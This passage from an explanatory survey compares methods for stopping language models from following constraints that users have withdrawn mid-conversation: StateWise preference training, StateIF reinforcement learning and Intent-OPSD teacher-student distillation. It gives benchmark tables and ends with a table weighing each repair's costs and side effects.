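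This training taught the model to keep a record but made relapse worse. It showed the model good replies but never marked following a withdrawn rule as a mistake. The record was 92% accurate on familiar conversations, but when the test included kinds of constraint that the model hadn't trained on, the whole record was right in only 51% of turns.

The third stage supplies the missing signal through *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies to the same conversation. In about 70% of the pairs, the worse reply is one of the model's own relapses and the better reply passed every check. In the rest, the worse reply breaks an active constraint. Training makes the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely. It also compares the model with a frozen copy of itself to keep it from changing too much. This stage used 931 pairs and took 17 minutes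 on two graphics processors.

The next table shows results on 300 conversations that included unfamiliar kinds of constraint. The last column gives accuracy on IFEval, a standard test of following instructions in a single message.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Relapse rate | Persistence | Conversations without error | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.130 | 0.799 | 29.0% | 72.5% |
| Untrained, with a correct list of active constraints | 0.148 | 0.877 | 39.0% | not tested |
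| After stage two | 0.246 | 0.853 | 32.7% | 66.7% |
| After stage three | 0.094 | 0.834 | 37.0% | 66.0% |
| Halfway between untrained and fully trained | 0.152 | 0.885 | 41.3% | 70.6% |

Stage three cut relapse by more than half without making the record more accurate, so the model got better at following its record. Varshney and Yadav also varied the training pairs to see what mattered. When they swapped the better and worse labels in half the pairs, relapse stayed at 0.242. When all the pairs were about active constraints, it rose to 0.284. With only the relapse pairs, it fell to 0.142, so the model needed examples of relapse but also benefited from the other pairs.

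The improvement over the untrained model is smaller and less certain than the drop from 0.246 to 0.094. A second training run on Llama lowered the relapse rate from 0.124 to 0.097, which could be chance. On conversations with new phrasings, the rate fell from 0.168 to 0.134, a borderline result. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved more clearly, from 0.230 to 0.144. In all these tests, more conversations were free of errors after training.

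The main side effect was that the model became worse at following ordinary instructions. Its accuracy on IFEval fell by 6.5 points, and nearly all of that drop came before stage three. On the third turn of Multi-IF, a test in which users only add constraints, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. The model may have become too specialised, because the training covered just 12 kinds of constraint, all about the form of a reply.

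The last row of the table shows an attempt to undo this damage by averaging the numbers inside the untrained and trained models. The blend recovered most of the lost accuracy on IFEval and all of it on Multi-IF, and had the most conversations without error. But its relapse rate returned to about its level before training. A developer using this method has to choose between fewer relapses and better general performance. Varshney and Yadav suggest that mixing ordinary instructions into the training might avoid this choice, but they didn't test it.

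### Rewards for following a changing state

Yang's StateIF covers more kinds of change, including exceptions, conditions and expiry. It uses 12,900 turns from simulated conversations to train a model that reasons before replying.

The first step, called a *cold start*, teaches the model to begin its reasoning by writing out the current state, then to plan, reply and check the result. To produce examples, Yang gave a stronger assistant a correct summary of each constraint in ordinary sentences, such as one saying that the user had asked to skip a table for a single reply and that the reply had passed. The model in training doesn't see this summary, so it has to work out the state from the conversation. An earlier version of the summary contained database labels, which would never appear in a real conversation, and 35.4% of the assistant's reasoning copied them.

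The second step uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries several replies and training favours those with higher rewards. The reward for a reply is a weighted version of the score that Yang uses to choose training replies:

*R* = (weighted share of active constraints met) − *λ* × (weighted share of ended constraints still followed)

The number *λ* sets the size of the penalty for relapse. The weights give more importance to constraints that have just changed, including any that return after an exception. At turn 7 of the dinner conversation, the price-ordering constraint applies again, along with four others. If it had twice the weight of the others, a reply that violated only this constraint would score 4/6, or 0.67, on the active constraints. With equal weights, the same reply would score 0.8.

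The model also receives a smaller reward for an accurate state and loses points for repetitive reasoning or invented constraints. The state reward penalizes false entries as well as missing ones, so the model can't score well by listing as many constraints as possible.

Yang tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on five public benchmarks. Average scores rose by 6.4, 10.3 and 12.7 points respectively. The largest model gained 14.7 points on measures of conversation and 8.6 on measures of single messages.

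The improvement was greatest late in long conversations. On SEQUOR, the share of replies that met every constraint fell by 16 to 33 points over the first 30 turns for the untrained models, but by only about 3 points for the trained ones. StateIF also improved single-message performance at every model size, whereas StateWise reduced it. StateIF's training data includes constraints on content and style as well as format, which may have helped, but the two studies used different models and tests.

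StateIF's effect on relapse is unknown. It penalises relapse during training, but Yang reports no relapse rate afterwards, and the benchmarks mainly measure whether replies meet the active constraints. Varshney and Yadav's second stage improved persistence but nearly doubled relapse, so a gain on one measure doesn't guarantee a gain on the other. Yang also doesn't test the cold start without the rewards, so it is hard to tell which produced the improvement.

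On MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, StateIF scored 50.9%, against 57.8% for ImpRIF, a method that trains the same model to reason about complicated single requests. According to Yang, users in MultiChallenge never withdraw a constraint, so a detailed record of changes helps less there. StateIF did better on the other three tests in Yang's comparison.

### A teacher that sees only the current task

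Chen and colleagues' Intent-OPSD uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, and doesn't ask the model to write a record. The student reads the whole conversation, while the teacher reads a single message that states only the current task. The teacher's settings never change.

Suppose the user buying onions suggests two bags instead of four and then rejects the idea. The teacher is given a problem about four bags, with no mention of two. If the user accepts the idea, the teacher is given a problem about two bags. As the student writes an answer, the program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next word or part of a word, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. If the student gives a high probability to "2 bags" after the user has rejected that number, training shifts its probabilities towards "4".

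This works only when the teacher can do the task, so Chen and colleagues kept only problems the teacher solved in both the original and revised versions. They compared the method with ordinary supervised training, in which the student learns to copy the teacher's correct answers. The table gives average accuracy for four fairly small models across maths, programming, database queries and function calls.

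| Training | Uninterrupted | Neutral questions | Suggestion accepted | Suggestion rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 42.7% | 41.0% | 31.5% |
| Copying correct answers | 55.6% | 51.8% | 43.0% | 39.1% |
| Intent-OPSD | 59.4% | 55.6% | 50.9% | 38.6% |

Overall, Intent-OPSD raised accuracy by 10.8 points over the untrained models and by 3.7 points over copying. It was clearly better than copying when the user accepted a change, but no better when the user rejected one.

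Training also didn't reduce the loss of accuracy caused by a rejected suggestion. Before training, accuracy was 14.6 points lower after a rejection than in an uninterrupted conversation. After Intent-OPSD, it was 20.9 points lower. The models improved in general, but they improved least in the case that best tests whether they ignore inactive content. After four rejected suggestions, the models scored 26.8% before training, compared with 38.6% when trained by copying and 35.2% when trained with Intent-OPSD.

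The largest gain, 21.5 points, was on function calls, where choosing the right value is often enough to fix the answer. Programming improved by only about 2 points, perhaps because the model can correctly infer what the user wants and still write a faulty program.

The method needs a complete and correct statement of the active task for every training conversation. Chen and colleagues had these statements because they built the conversations from existing problems. To train on real chats, a developer would first have to work out which requests were still in force, and mistakes there would teach the model to follow the wrong requests. Once trained, the model needs neither the teacher nor the extra statement, so each reply takes no extra computation.

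### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on which error the assistant makes. If giving it a correct list of active constraints fixes the answer, it needs help tracking them. If it still follows a withdrawn constraint despite the list, removing the old request from its context or training it on cases where it made this mistake is more likely to help.

| Repair | What it needs | Error it addresses | Cost and side effects |
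|---|---|---|---|
| Final recap or snowball | The user's earlier messages | Details lost when they arrive gradually | Longer prompts; repeats ended constraints too |
| Asking the model to list the conditions | A capable model | Losing track of the current request | Longer replies; made Llama 3.1 8B worse on every measure |
| Mediator | A second model that rewrites the conversation | Scattered details | An extra call per reply; a wrong rewrite misleads the assistant |
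| List of active constraints | An accurate record | Dropped constraints | Longer prompts; didn't reduce relapse |
| ReBIND's compiled specification | An accurate record that can replace the conversation | Relapse | 1.49 times the tokens; more unreadable code; loses unrecorded context |
| Note about a withdrawal | Knowledge of what has ended | Some relapses | Little extra text; a "do not follow" list increased relapse in another test |
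| Ledger the user confirms | The user's attention and repeatable checks | Losses the user would otherwise miss | Effort for the user; no test of whether it works |
| StateWise | Scripted conversations, checkers and access to the model's internals | Relapse, through its third stage | 6.5 points lower on IFEval; losses when constraints accumulate |
| StateIF | Simulated conversations, checkers and reinforcement learning | Constraints dropped over many turns | Extra reasoning per reply; effect on relapse unknown; behind ImpRIF on MultiChallenge |
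| Intent-OPSD | A correct statement of the active task for each training conversation | Scattered details and accepted changes | No extra cost per reply; no advantage over copying after rejected suggestions |
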